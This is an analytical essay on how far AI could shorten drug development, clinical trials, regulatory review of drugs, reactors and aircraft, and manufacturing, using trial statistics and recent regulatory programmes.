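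More data may help only if researchers can make sense of them. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) quotes the venture capitalist Robert Nelsen, who expects AI to disrupt the industry once it has better data on cells and populations. It also quotes the science writer Derek Lowe, who doubts that anyone knows how to clean up the existing cell data for machine learning, or whether that is possible. Investors have put more than \$40 billion into AI drug companies this decade, so the problem probably hasn't gone unsolved for lack of money.

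Trial results could eventually settle the question, but it will take many of them. Researchers would need about 95 completed programmes to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the Phase 2 success rate from 36% to 50%, or about 15 if the rate doubled to 72%. The 117 drugs in the 2026 count could be enough to detect the smaller improvement if most of them finish Phase 2.

A fair comparison would also require companies to state before a trial what AI had contributed, so that they could not drop the label from failures or add it to successes. Researchers would then compare each drug with conventional drugs for the same disease whose targets had similar supporting evidence. A higher success rate on new targets, followed by success in Phase 3, would be much better evidence than another good result against a target that a hundred companies are already pursuing.

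## Could AI make clinical trials themselves shorter?

In early 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel remarked to Dario Amodei that most clinical trials fail because the drug doesn't work. Amodei replied that trials will go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast", and Patel then supposed that they take a year. Teslo, who co-founded a project to reform clinical trials, objected that this runs two variables together. The success rate of a trial depends on how good the drug is. Its speed depends on how long it takes to recruit patients, satisfy regulators and wait for results. (Teslo attributes the one-year figure to Amodei, but in the transcript it is Patel's.)

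Cutting the three phases of clinical trials to 12 months in total would roughly halve the time from preclinical work to approval. In the averages from Sertkaya and colleagues, the trials take 70 of the 117 months, so the total would fall to 59.

Teslo is right that trials can't be smaller or shorter just because a drug is more likely to work, but they can be if the drug has a larger effect.

### How a stronger drug shortens a trial

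Many Phase 3 trials count events such as heart attacks, fractures or deaths. Researchers give half the patients the drug and half a placebo, then wait until there have been enough events to tell whether the drug prevents some of them. The hazard ratio, $HR$, is the event rate in the drug group divided by the rate in the placebo group. After $d$ events, the random error in the logarithm of this ratio is about $2/\sqrt{d}$. For an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level, the effect has to be about 2.8 times as large as the error, which gives

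$$d = \frac{4 \times 2.8^2}{(\ln HR)^2} \approx \frac{31.4}{(\ln HR)^2}$$

The table applies this to a hypothetical disease in which untreated patients have events at a rate of 5% a year. In the last column, 200 new patients join every month until the trial has enough events.

| Events prevented | Hazard ratio | Events needed | Patients, if each takes part for three years | Months, if 200 join each month |
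|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 2,830 | 21,300 | 90 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 630 | 5,000 | 42 |
| 35% | 0.65 | 170 | 1,460 | 22 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 65 | 620 | 15 |

A trial of a drug that prevents half of all events needs about a tenth as many events as a trial of one that prevents a fifth. The trial's length falls by less, from 42 months to 15, because patients who have just joined contribute few events. For this one phase, 15 months is still close to the year that Patel supposed.

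The number of events a trial needs depends on the size of the drug's effect, not on how confident people are in the drug. Even if everyone is certain that a drug prevents 20% of heart attacks, a trial still needs about 630 heart attacks among its participants to demonstrate it. AI that weeds out useless drugs would therefore raise the share of trials that succeed without shortening the successful ones.

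Researchers also don't know the hazard ratio in advance, so they usually plan for a modest effect and check the results at agreed points. Teslo notes in a footnote that a trial can stop early if the benefit is overwhelming, but doesn't regard this as a general solution. Whether it could become one depends on how many drugs with such large benefits AI finds. Amodei expects many whose safety and efficacy will be "really crisp and clear", and suggests relaxing rules that date from "an era of drugs that barely work". A reader replying to Teslo on Asimov Press argues that if every patient with a chronic disease were perfectly healthy a few months after taking a new drug, we probably wouldn't need 15 years of studies.

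### What still takes thousands of patients or several years

The reader's argument works well for showing that a drug helps now, but less well for showing what happens later. In the 15-month trial above, the average patient has taken part for only about seven months when the trial ends. That is too short to tell whether the benefit lasts five years, or whether the drug starts to damage the liver after three.

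Rare harms also need large numbers. Suppose a drug seriously harms one patient in 1,000. The chance that 3,000 treated patients include no case at all is

$$(1 - 0.001)^{3000} \approx 0.05$$

Researchers need to treat about 3,000 patients without seeing a single case of a harm to be 95% confident that it is rarer than one in 1,000. In the trial with 620 patients, only 310 receive the drug, which is enough to rule out harms that affect more than about one in 100. A stronger drug doesn't change this calculation. If the harm also occurs without the drug, as heart attacks do, researchers need many more patients to detect a small increase.

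Regulators could approve a very effective drug after a small trial and look for rare harms afterwards. This may be worthwhile for a disease that would otherwise kill most patients. It is much less attractive for a pill that ten million fairly healthy people would take for decades, since a harm to one in 1,000 would affect 10,000 people.

Clinical trials can remain long and expensive even when most of them succeed, as in osteoporosis, a disease that weakens the bones. Rats whose ovaries have been removed lose bone much as women do after menopause, and their response to a drug predicts the human response unusually well. Teslo reports that 83.7% of Phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with an average of 57.8% across diseases. Yet these trials typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost between \$500 million and \$1 billion, and only two candidates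 remain in late-stage development.

The formula explains why these trials are so large. If 1% of untreated participants break a bone each year and the drug prevents 30% of these fractures, researchers need about 250 fractures and must follow about 9,800 people for three years to see them. These inputs are hypothetical, but the result is close to the lower end of Teslo's range. If AI made success certain, companies would avoid the one trial in six that now fails, but the other five would be just as long and expensive as before.

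### Measuring something sooner

A surrogate endpoint is an earlier marker that stands in for the outcome patients care about. For example, osteoporosis researchers could measure bone density instead of waiting for fractures. If a drug raised average density by half a standard deviation compared with placebo, a trial would need only about 126 participants to detect the effect, because even the large majority who never break a bone provide a useful measurement. Surrogate endpoints probably save more time than any other method that could shorten trials for slow diseases. However, a trial this small would provide very little information about rare harms.

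Surrogates also affect which diseases companies study. According to a 2015 study of cancer research that Teslo cites, the FDA accepted short-term surrogates in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers but only about half of those for solid tumours, and blood cancers attracted 112% more private research investment. The study estimated that bringing a treatment to market a year sooner raises investment by 7% to 23%. Blood cancers differ from solid tumours in other ways too, so surrogates may not explain the whole gap.

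A drug can improve the marker without helping the patient. Novartis's drug pelacarsen lowers blood levels of lipoprotein(a), a particle that carries cholesterol. In September 2026, Novartis announced that the drug had not reduced major heart attacks or strokes in a late-stage trial (Beasley, 2026, *AI companies run virtual human drug trials*). If regulators had accepted lipoprotein(a) as a surrogate, doctors might now be prescribing a drug that doesn't protect their patients.

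To avoid such mistakes, researchers compare changes in a marker with later outcomes across many completed trials. AI could do this analysis quickly and suggest markers that people have missed. But Teslo describes a 12-year effort to get bone density accepted for osteoporosis trials, and blames the delay on scattered data, weak funding and a slow, opaque regulatory process. Each company held its own trial data, and none had much reason to pay for a marker that its competitors could use for free.

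Sharing the data would therefore do more to shorten osteoporosis trials than a better algorithm would. The problem is harder for a disease with few effective drugs, because researchers may have no trials in which both the marker and the patients improved. Without such trials, AI can't infer how a change in the marker relates to a change in patients' health.

### Running the same trial faster

Teslo thinks AI can already help "at the margins" by choosing better hospitals for a trial, matching patients to it, drafting regulatory documents and handling data. How much calendar time this saves depends on which steps are holding up the trial.

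Faster recruitment would shorten trials, but patients would still need time to have events. In the table above, a drug that prevents 20% of events needs a 42-month trial if 200 patients join each month. If better matching and better hospitals doubled recruitment to 400 a month, the trial would still last about 30 months and would enroll about 11,800 patients instead of 8,400. AI can find eligible patients whom doctors have overlooked, but in a crowded field it may only move patients from one company's trial to another's.

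Paperwork matters most before the first trial. In the United States, a company must submit an Investigational New Drug (IND) application to the FDA before it tests a new drug in people. *Operation TrialBlazer*, a reform plan from the US health department (HHS), puts the average time from a company's request for a preliminary meeting to its IND submission at 380 days. The FDA then has 30 days to object. Most of the delay therefore comes while the company is preparing its application, and language models seem well suited to helping with that work.

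However, companies spend much of that time producing data. The FDA says that some submit more manufacturing data than a first trial requires, and that collecting only the necessary data can save 6 to 12 months. Writing up the unnecessary data faster would save much less. Even saving 12 months would shorten the 117-month average by about a tenth, speeding up the whole sequence by a factor of 1.11.

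Models can also reduce the number of patients who receive a placebo. Researchers train a model on earlier patients to predict how each participant would have done without the drug, then use the predictions to remove some of the random variation from the results. If the predictions have a correlation of $r$ with actual outcomes, the trial needs $1-r^2$ times as many patients. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the number needed by a quarter, and 0.7 reduces it by about half. Because the trial still assigns people at random, a poor model wastes effort but doesn't make a useless drug look effective.

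Dropping the placebo group would save more. If a model perfectly predicted how patients would do on placebo, a trial could use a quarter as many patients, because it would need no placebo group and that group's random error would be gone from the comparison. But any mistake in the model would then look like an effect of the drug. In the trial of REC-994, Recursion's drug for malformed blood vessels, lesions shrank in 28% of patients on placebo. A model that had predicted 10% would have made the drug seem much better than it was.

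Adaptive trials let researchers change a trial while it is running, according to rules they set in advance. About 64% of drugs fail in Phase 2. If a check halfway through caught half of these failures, the average Phase 2 trial would be 16% shorter, and hospitals could use the freed places to test other drugs. Trials of drugs that work would be no shorter unless the effect was large enough to stop the trial early, and trials stopped early for this reason tend to overestimate the benefit.

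Platform trials test several drugs against a shared control group. Testing four drugs in separate trials with 300 patients per group takes 2,400 patients, while one platform trial takes 1,500. Researchers can also add a new drug at hospitals that are already taking part instead of building a new network. Platform trials depend mainly on statistics and organisation, and researchers can run them without AI. But their benefits would grow if AI supplied more candidates, because a platform makes each additional candidate cheaper to test.

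### Can a simulation replace a trial?

Several companies now simulate trials before anyone runs them. BioinvestGPT, a start-up in Copenhagen, uses DNA data to model patients who meet a trial's entry criteria, and then models the drug's effect on them. In July 2026 it gave Reuters its forecasts for several prominent trials. By October, Beasley reports, it had been right about five of six:

| Drug or vaccine | Forecast | Correct? |
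|---|---|---|
| Del-desiran (muscular dystrophy) | Insignificant benefit | Yes |
| Moderna and Merck's melanoma vaccine | Success | Yes |
| Wainua (heart disease) | Weak benefit | Yes |
| Ziltivekimab (heart disease) | Failure | Yes |
| Vaxcyte's pneumococcal vaccine | Success | Yes |
| Pelacarsen (heart disease) | Success | No |

The company shared these forecasts before the results came out, so it couldn't adjust them afterwards. The most impressive forecast was for del-desiran. Novartis's chief executive had predicted peak sales of \$5 billion a year, and Novartis's shares fell 11% when the trial failed, so investors had clearly expected a better result.

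Six forecasts are still very few. Coin tosses would get at least five right 11% of the time, and the 95% confidence interval for the system's true accuracy runs from 36% to nearly 100%. Four of the six results were disappointing, if we count Wainua's weak benefit, so someone who predicted disappointment every time would have been right four times.

More evidence should come soon. BioinvestGPT also predicts that Biogen's litifilimab will fail in two Phase 3 lupus trials, and that zasocitinib, the psoriasis pill now awaiting FDA approval, will fail in Phase 2 for Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis. Puls Biznesu's *Kasandryczne prognozy dla AstraZeneki i Novo Nordisku. AI przewiduje niepowodzenie badań* (2026) reports that in December the company published forecasts for ten trials by AstraZeneca, Novo Nordisk and other Nordic companies. These forecasts will be a fair test if someone counts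 them all and compares their accuracy with that of ordinary analysts.

If the accuracy of five in six proved real for good and bad drugs alike, and companies ran Phase 2 trials only for drugs that the simulation predicted would work, the success rate would rise from 36% to about 74%. Companies would finally have a use for surplus candidates, since they would have to simulate about 590 to fill 241 places in Phase 2. They would also abandon one in six of the drugs that would have worked, and the trials would take as long as before. Francisco Beca of QuantHealth, another simulation company, similarly describes the goal as running fewer trials that are going to fail.

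A simulation would have to be much more accurate to serve as proof that a drug works. BioinvestGPT's co-founder Bragi Lovetrue told Beasley that the pelacarsen forecast failed because "we got the mechanism wrong". The model did not account for inherited differences in the size of the lipoprotein. The company worked this out after the human trial contradicted its forecast.

New medicines are hard to simulate mainly because results in cells and animals are a poor substitute for data from people, and for an unfamiliar target, human data may not exist until someone runs a trial. Teslo describes a loop in which better models need better trial data, so the models can improve no faster than the trials that supply it.

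Using a simulation to decide which trials go ahead could even slow this learning. Diana Gallagher of Biogen points out that only two biologic drugs are approved for lupus, so an algorithm that relies on past results may be biased towards predicting failure. If companies followed the algorithm, they would never run the trials that could prove it wrong. Biogen has an interest in doubting a forecast that its own drug will fail, but the argument holds for any disease with a long record of failures. Companies could reduce the problem by occasionally testing drugs that the simulation predicts will fail.

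The FDA is encouraging a narrower use of modelling. Its draft guidance describes how companies can choose the first human dose using computer models of a drug's effects on the body, instead of relying on animal tests. If the model is wrong, doctors can find out by watching a few volunteers closely, which is much safer than finding out after approval.

### Letting human tests start sooner

If human data limit how fast the models improve, small early trials are worth speeding up even when the drug fails. Teslo distinguishes these "learning" trials from the large Phase 3 trials that confirm a result, and recommends Australia's approach. There, an ethics committee reviews most early trials and the national regulator only has to be notified, though it can still inspect or stop a trial. In the United States, both an ethics board and the FDA review a drug's first trial before it begins.

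Australian sites start giving patients drugs about twice as fast as American ones, according to Teslo's informal interviews with industry leaders. These interviews are weak evidence, but American officials also believe the US is behind. Cooley's *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026), a law firm's summary, quotes the former FDA commissioner Martin Makary as saying that getting permission for a first trial takes about 380 days in the US and 220 in China. China has also started four times as many Phase 1 trials as the US since at least 2024. Some of China's speed comes from letting researchers start their own trials of treatments such as gene therapies, which the US health department says involves trade-offs in oversight and quality.

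In September 2026 the FDA (2026) announced the final design of a pilot programme for first trials. A company prepares its application with a qualified research institution, such as a university hospital. The FDA reviews each part as it becomes ready instead of waiting for the whole application, and ethics review and trial site preparation can go on at the same time. Overlapping these steps shortens the critical path. The FDA can still block a trial, so the pilot is more cautious than the Australian system.

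The pilot has no results yet. The FDA planned to choose the institutions by the end of 2026 and receive the first applications in 2027, according to BioCentury's *FDA moving fast on expedited IND pilot* (2026). MRCT Center (2026), a clinical trials research group, warned in August that the extra institutions could add complexity, cost and conflicts of interest. It asked the FDA to judge the pilot by participants' safety and total development time. Total time matters because a faster application achieves little if the drug then waits months for a hospital to sign a contract.

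Other reforms concern late trials. Revised draft guidance from the FDA clarifies when a company can rely on one rigorous pivotal trial plus confirmatory evidence, rather than two such trials. This could save a lot of money and free thousands of trial places for other drugs, but it saves less time if the company would have run both trials at once. Relying on one trial also makes it easier for a useless drug to look beneficial. At the usual significance level, the chance of this is about one in 40 in a single trial, but only one in 1,600 in both of two trials. The confirmatory evidence has to make up for much of that difference.

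The most radical proposal is to abandon the sequence of phases. On 30 September, HHS (2026) launched SURPASS, a programme to change how researchers design and conduct trials. Jensen (2026) reports in *HHS kicks off new programs to speed clinical trials* that the department is offering money for innovative proposals while it considers ending the traditional phased system. A continuous trial could start with a few volunteers and add patients as evidence accumulates, without stopping for months while the company analyses one phase and sets up the next. The three phases take 70 months on average, including these pauses. Removing the pauses would shorten trials for every drug, whatever the size of its effect, and wouldn't require an AI model to predict human biology.

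## Can AI speed up regulatory review and certification?

After a product is tested, a regulator still has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. AI can speed up the writing, reading and comparing of documents in this process. It can do much less to speed up inspections, and it can't supply evidence that nobody has collected. Regulators' large time savings so far have come mostly from other changes, such as moving an application to the front of the queue or running several reviews at once.

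### Where the time goes

Approval involves six kinds of work or waiting, which often overlap.

| Part | What holds it up | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the application | Writing and checking documents | Save a lot of time if the data already exist |
| Reading it | Reviewers' hours | Save a lot of time, minus the time spent checking the AI |
| Questions and answers | Both sides, and sometimes new analyses | Speed up searching and drafting |
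| Inspections | People visiting factories and test sites | Help choose sites and prepare visits |
| Waiting in a queue | Too few reviewers | Shorten the queue if each application takes less work |
| Waiting for missing evidence | A new trial, experiment or flight | Little, unless the regulator accepts a simulation |

A regulator that reads an application in half the time may still take as long to decide if it has to wait for an inspection or a missing test.

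### Drug reviews tend to end at the deadline

The FDA aims to decide on 90% of standard applications within ten months and 90% of priority applications within six. For novel drugs, the clock starts only after a 60-day period in which the agency checks that the application is complete, so the real limits are 12 and 8 months from submission. The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for the year to September 2025 shows that the median time to approval has stayed close to these two figures in most years since 2016. (The average of 16.2 months from Sertkaya and colleagues is longer, probably because it covers older applications and includes drugs that the FDA sent back at least once.)

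Individual approvals also cluster just below the deadline. Of the 11 novel drugs that were submitted for priority review and approved in the same fiscal year, ten took between 7.3 and 8.0 months. Reviewers seem to plan their work around the deadline, because if the amount of work determined the approval date, simple applications should finish well before complicated ones. Reviewing a novel drug takes about 7,850 hours of staff time, or nearly four years of full-time work, but a tool that saved a thousand of those hours might not change the approval date unless the FDA also moved the deadline.

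The FDA launched Elsa, an AI assistant for its staff, in June 2025, so we can't learn much about its effect from these figures. *FDA's AI Tool Can Now Review Your Submission in Six Minutes*, a law firm's briefing by Wagner, repeats the agency's statement that tasks which took reviewers two to three days now take six minutes. That would make them at least 160 times as fast. But the FDA also says human experts verify all of Elsa's inputs, analyses and output. If the checking took half a day, the same tasks would be only four to six times as fast.

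When the FDA announced version 4.0 of its AI tool in May 2026, it described new features and a connection to more than 40 of its data sources, but gave no figure for how much sooner drugs are approved. By December 2025, more than 70% of FDA staff had chosen to use the tool. This suggests they find it helpful, though possibly for tasks such as writing emails rather than reviewing drugs.

AI could save more time by helping companies get their applications right the first time. In preliminary figures, 76% of priority applications and 68% of standard ones filed in fiscal 2024 won approval in the first round. A company whose application fails must fix the problems and resubmit, and the FDA then allows itself up to six more months to review a substantial resubmission. Software that finds a missing analysis or two tables that disagree could prevent some of these failures. It wouldn't help a company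 whose trial was too small or whose factory failed its inspection.

### The FDA's priority vouchers

In June 2025, the FDA announced a voucher program to shorten reviews to one to two months. Companies could receive a voucher if their products served one of five national priorities, such as affordability or domestic manufacturing. McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, counts 22 vouchers and 12 approvals, and cites a Reuters report that the program brought several approvals forward by eight months or more.

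The measured speed depends on when the count starts. Martin Makary, the FDA commissioner at the time, said the agency had approved two cancer treatments in 44 and 55 days. Eglovitch (2026), in *This Week at FDA*, reports that these counts left out the time between submission and the FDA's acceptance of the application. The last column below comes from a table by CSPI (2026), a consumer group that opposes the scheme.

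| Treatment | Days announced by Makary | Days from submission | Days from voucher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernexeos (lung cancer) | 44 | 104 | 112 |
| Tecvayli combination (multiple myeloma) | 55 | 90 | 80 |
| Wegovy, higher dose (obesity) | – | 54 | 133 |

Even counting from the submission date starts late, because the FDA asks companies to send manufacturing data and proposed labelling at least 60 days before the rest of the application, according to its fact sheet *The Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Pilot Program*. None of the three treatments was an entirely new molecule. The program's first new molecule came in April 2026, according to the FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*. Comparing 54 days for a higher dose of Wegovy with 12 months for a drug that nobody has reviewed before would be unfair.

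Still, these reviews were much faster than the usual six to ten months, and the scheme's design can explain the speed without AI. Companies submitted parts of the application early, talked to the FDA more often and got the attention of senior officials. CSPI cites news reports that the FDA's dermatology division had to work exclusively on one voucher drug, bitopertin, and still asked for more time. A voucher can thus speed up one drug's review by delaying others. The FDA couldn't review every drug this way without more staff or less work per application.

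CSPI also worries about safety. It cites a study of drugs approved between 1997 and 2014, which found that drugs from the FDA's expedited programmes had 38% more safety-related label changes after approval than other drugs. This is a reason for caution, but weak evidence against reading applications faster. Expedited drugs often reach the market with less trial evidence, so they would probably need more label changes even if reviewers took their time.

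The FDA has awarded no vouchers since Makary left in May 2026. Reuters' sources say that applications no longer advance under the voucher scheme, but the US health department says the pilot is continuing. One of the scheme's 12 approvals, for the pancreatic cancer drug daraxonrasib, took about as long as is typical for breakthrough cancer drugs.

Staffing affects the parts of the process that vouchers don't cover. *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses*, from The FDA Group, a private consultancy, reports that the FDA lost many employees in 2025, yet most approvals that year still took the usual six to ten months. The FDA did worse on work not included in review times. It aims to schedule 90% of one common type of meeting with companies within 60 days, but managed 83% in fiscal 2025. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that staff shortages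 were still affecting drug developers in November 2026. A company that waits longer for advice may submit later, and the FDA's review times would not show that delay.

### Nuclear reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides whether a company may build and run a reactor. Axios' *AI-nuclear partnership aims to streamline licensing* (2025) reports that a 2025 executive order by President Trump gave the NRC 18 months to reach final decisions on applications for new reactors. The deadline alone doesn't show that reviews have sped up, and the NRC could meet it by working faster, asking fewer questions, or turning away incomplete applications.

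The clearest example of AI saving time is in preparing applications. Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) describes a demonstration in which Everstar's AI tool wrote a 208-page chapter in about a day. The US Department of Energy (DOE) says a team would normally need four to six weeks. An expert who read the chapter found it "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document" (a first draft).

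According to DOE's *Department of Energy Unleashes AI to Reduce Reactor Licensing Timelines*, the tool converted an existing safety analysis into the format that the NRC requires. The hardest work, determining whether the reactor was safe, was already done, and the tool's first draft still needs revising. If different teams write the chapters at the same time, finishing one five weeks early may not bring the application forward.

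The most ambitious figure for the review itself is a projection by Dave (2026), in *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, that an AI system for handling the exchange of questions and answers could cut the time by 65% and labour by up to 77%. In the same slides, Dave applies these savings to all US regulatory paperwork, which costs an estimated \$426.5 billion a year, and arrives at almost 1% of GDP. This assumes that a tax form or a building permit offers the same savings as a reactor licence. Even for reactors, a system that handles documents can't deliver a 65% time saving on a question that requires a new experiment.

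The NRC has already made larger gains by reorganising its work, without any change in the rules. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025) credits parallel reviews, better management and changes in how the NRC works with its safety advisory committee with cutting construction permit schedules by up to eight months.

It will be hard to tell how much AI speeds up reviews, because the NRC is changing several things at once. The NRC's *Licensing Efficiencies* lists AI pilots for tasks such as finding precedents and comparing documents. It also lists drafting safety evaluations earlier and cutting the estimated length of reviews by at least 15%. If reviews become 20% shorter next year, the agency won't know how much of the reduction came from AI unless it compares similar applications reviewed with and without it.

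Some reforms shift work from the regulator to the applicant. Under a pilot described in Nuclear News' *Westinghouse submits AP1000 design revision to NRC*, the applicant drafts the environmental impact statement under NRC supervision. This may be efficient, particularly if the applicant uses AI, but it reduces total work by less than it reduces the regulator's work.

Other reforms would remove checks. The NRC has proposed a rule to streamline its hearings. Energy Innovation Reform Project's *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (2026) recommends abolishing mandatory hearings and having the safety advisory committee concentrate on novel and high-risk issues. Whether these changes are worthwhile depends on how often hearings and routine committee reviews find a real problem. Any time saved wouldn't be evidence that AI had made review more efficient.

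### Aircraft have to fly

Aircraft certification depends heavily on physical tests. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *How it Works* calls testing the most rigorous phase. Officials audit the factory's quality system and inspect the aircraft, and the manufacturer carries out extensive ground and flight tests. AI can help prepare the engineering reports, but people still have to build and fly the aircraft.

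Simulation could replace some of the test flights needed to certify an aircraft. A manufacturer has to show, for example, that the aircraft remains stable with one engine out at a particular speed, altitude and angle of bank. Alonso, a co-author of a NASA-sponsored guide on the subject, told Aerospace America that predictions for many such situations are not accurate enough, and that nobody knows their margin of error.

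The second problem, not knowing how large a simulation's error is, may be more serious. Suppose a simulation predicts that an aircraft will beat a safety requirement by 10%. If engineers know the prediction is accurate to within 3%, the regulator can reasonably accept it without a flight test. If the error could be 15%, the aircraft might fail the requirement. If nobody knows the error, the regulator can't tell which case applies. AI may make simulations faster and more accurate, but engineers would still need flight data to know how far to trust them, especially for an unfamiliar design.

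Safety is another argument for simulation. In 2018, Patrick Safarian, a specialist at the FAA, argued that a good validated analysis can teach engineers much more than a test, according to Digital Engineering's *Live from CAASE*. A test covers one aircraft in one set of conditions, while a simulation can cover thousands, including some too dangerous to fly. But progress has been slow. In June 2026, Aviation Week's *DLR Sees Certification By Analysis Helping To Mature Technology Sooner* still described the approach as a long-pursued idea that had yet to materialise but might partly replace expensive tests.

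Flight tests also reveal problems that nobody predicted. Flying's *FAA Plans to Streamline Aircraft Certification Process* attributes the Boeing 777X's delays to problems with its design and parts, and to a test flight in late 2020 on which the nose pitched without a command from the pilots. Reading the documents faster would not have avoided the delay from that flight. Better simulation might have found the pitching problem earlier, but only if the simulation had modelled its cause.

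The FAA also began updating its rules for airliners in June 2026 so that manufacturers need fewer special conditions and exemptions, according to AeroXplorer's *FAA Moves to Accelerate Aircraft Certification With New Rule Proposal*. A new technology that the current rules don't cover can require a separate negotiation. Clearer rules would save every manufacturer the time spent negotiating, with or without AI, and needn't make aircraft less safe.

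### What if applicants write more than regulators can read?

AI makes documents easier to write, so regulators may receive more of them, and longer ones. Suppose an agency can review 75 applications a year and companies start to submit 90. Reviewers would have to spend 17% less time on each application to prevent a backlog. If applications also became 50% longer and the work grew in proportion, reviewers would have to review each one in 44% less time than an application of that length would take at their current pace.

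So far, there is no sign that AI has increased the number of applications for new medicines. The FDA received 75 applications for novel drugs in fiscal 2025, the same as the average for the previous five years. Each one requires successful trials, so better writing tools can't produce many more of them. Applications to change how an approved medicine is made are cheaper to prepare. The FDA received 1,667 that needed approval in advance, 33% more than the five-year average. The figures don't show that AI caused the increase, and companies may just be changing suppliers or factories more often.

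Documents that need no new evidence will probably increase the most. Wagner reports that AI-written petitions, public comments and regulatory submissions are proliferating, but gives no counts. A large number of comments can delay a decision if officials have to read them all, even when most make the same few points. AI is well suited to grouping near-identical comments, though an official would want to check that it hadn't discarded any that identified a new hazard.

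The FDA has had more trouble hiring than raising money. Drug companies pay fees for reviews, and the total rises with the agency's workload, so more applications should bring in money for more reviewers. The agency ended fiscal 2025 with \$414 million in fees carried forward, but hired only 24 people towards its targets, compared with 100 the year before. AI could be particularly useful here because it can add capacity when the agency has money but can't quickly hire trained staff.

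### Would AI miss the same hazards as the applicant?

Early versions of Elsa made serious mistakes. Wagner cites reports from July 2025 that it had referred to studies that do not exist. The FDA Group's *FDA Launches Its AI Tool 'Elsa' Ahead of Schedule* reports that, during internal testing, Elsa also gave staff inaccurate and incomplete answers about drugs the FDA had already approved. One employee said that AI "decidedly cannot" replace staff or cut review times. We can infer little about the current version from these reports, because the FDA has upgraded the tool several times and switched to a different underlying model in March 2026.

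Reviewers can catch an invented study fairly easily, because they won't find it when they look for it. Omissions are harder to catch. If Elsa summarises 10,000 pages and leaves out a cluster of liver injuries, nothing in the summary will prompt the reviewer to look for them.

The risk grows if the applicant and the regulator rely on similar models. Suppose the company's checks and the regulator's checks each miss 10% of hazards. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of hazards get past both. But if the regulator's checks miss half of the hazards that the company's checks missed, 5% get past both. Human experts share blind spots too, since they often have the same training, but a single popular model could repeat the same blind spot across thousands of applications.

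Companies will also learn to write for the software. Wagner advises them to make their submissions "AI-ready" by using terms consistently and letting readers trace conclusions back to the data. This should also make honest applications easier for people to check. But a company that learns to write for the software could also learn which wording makes it less likely to flag a weak result.

Software can apply the same checks to every page of every submission, whereas human reviewers get tired and disagree with one another. It can also recalculate each table and compare a company's claims with all of its earlier filings, which no human team has time to do. Even a mediocre tool, used as a second check, would find some problems that reviewers had missed, as long as they didn't become less careful because they expected the tool to catch everything.

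AI improves reliability most clearly when it reads an application in addition to a human reviewer, but this saves no time. Replacing the reviewer saves the most time but makes the AI's mistakes matter more. An agency could choose between the two by testing the AI on old applications for products that later turned out to be dangerous, and counting how many of the hazards it finds. The products would have to be obscure enough that the AI hadn't learned about them in training.

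### How much would faster approval help?

In the five-stage example, approval takes one year out of fifteen. Making it instantaneous would cut the total to 14 years, a speedup of 1.07. In the averages from Sertkaya and colleagues, FDA review takes 16.2 of 117 months. Cutting review to two months for every drug, as the voucher scheme was meant to do for a few, would make the whole sequence 1.14 times as fast.

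These gains are small compared with what faster trials could achieve, but they would matter to patients. Eight months is a long time for someone with pancreatic cancer, and by this stage the drug already exists and will probably be approved. Faster approval would also matter more if the earlier stages sped up. If invention were instantaneous and testing took two years instead of six, the total would be seven years, and instant approval would then speed up the process by a factor of 1.17.

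The FDA's review capacity could matter more than its review time. In the earlier example, 400 drugs enter trials each year and 57 reach the FDA. If AI and larger trial networks doubled that number, the FDA would need about 215 more full-time staff at today's hours per application, or tools that halved the work per application. Either would cost very little compared with running twice as many trials. But if the FDA did neither, approvals would stay at about 50 a year, even with twice as many drugs completing trials.

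## Can AI speed up manufacturing and adoption?

After approval, a company has to make the product in quantity, and people have to start using it. In the five-stage example these two stages take four years, so making both instant would save as much time as making invention instant. AI can help with the planning and teaching they involve, but it has much less effect on how fast contractors build a factory, cells grow or airlines replace their aircraft. Robots could speed up some of this physical work, but companies would have to build the robots first.

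Alexander Fleming noticed penicillin's effect in 1928, but the drug did not become commercially available until 1945. Fleming had only an unstable secretion from a mould and no way to produce it at scale, and scientists largely ignored his paper for the first decade. Howard Florey and Ernst Chain's team then took up the work and, with help from American laboratories, had a usable drug within a few years. Manufacturing was a real obstacle, but most of the delay came from neglect. *Despite The Hype, Innovation Isn’t Getting Any Faster. Here’s Why* (Satell, 2026) concludes that turning a breakthrough into something useful is a human problem, which chips and software won't make much faster. But software that searches old papers for promising leads might considerably shorten delays caused by neglect.

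### From a laboratory process to a factory

Many newer medicines are biologics, which living cells produce. Scientists insert the gene for a protein into cells, pick out the cells that make it reliably and freeze a stock of them. Operators then grow the cells in large tanks, purify the protein and put it into vials, as *Immune-Mediated Inflammatory Diseases* describes. According to *Further accelerating biologics development from DNA to IND*, companies can now routinely go from the gene to an application for a first trial in six months.

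Overlapping the steps accounts for part of the time saved. Temporarily modified cells make enough protein for early tests while scientists are still choosing the permanent cell line. That choice takes two and a half months, partly because the cells need time to multiply. AI could plan the tests and write the application, but even if everything apart from the cell line took no time, the six-month process would still take two and a half months.

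Moving to a commercial plant takes much longer. A process that works in a small tank may behave differently in a large one, and experiments at full size are impractical. Engineers therefore study a small-scale model of the commercial process instead (Kochanowski and Malphettes, 2013, *Technology transfer and scale down model development strategy for biotherapeutics*). AI could plausibly reduce the number of experiments this takes.

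Transferring the manufacturing process for a new vaccine and setting up a plant typically takes three to four years, according to *Applying lessons from the Ebola vaccine experience for SARS-CoV-2*. Merck had clinical data on its Ebola vaccine in 2017 and 2018, but regulators expected it to prove the process at the final manufacturing site before they could approve the vaccine. Manufacturing therefore limited how soon the vaccine could be approved, even though it officially comes after approval.

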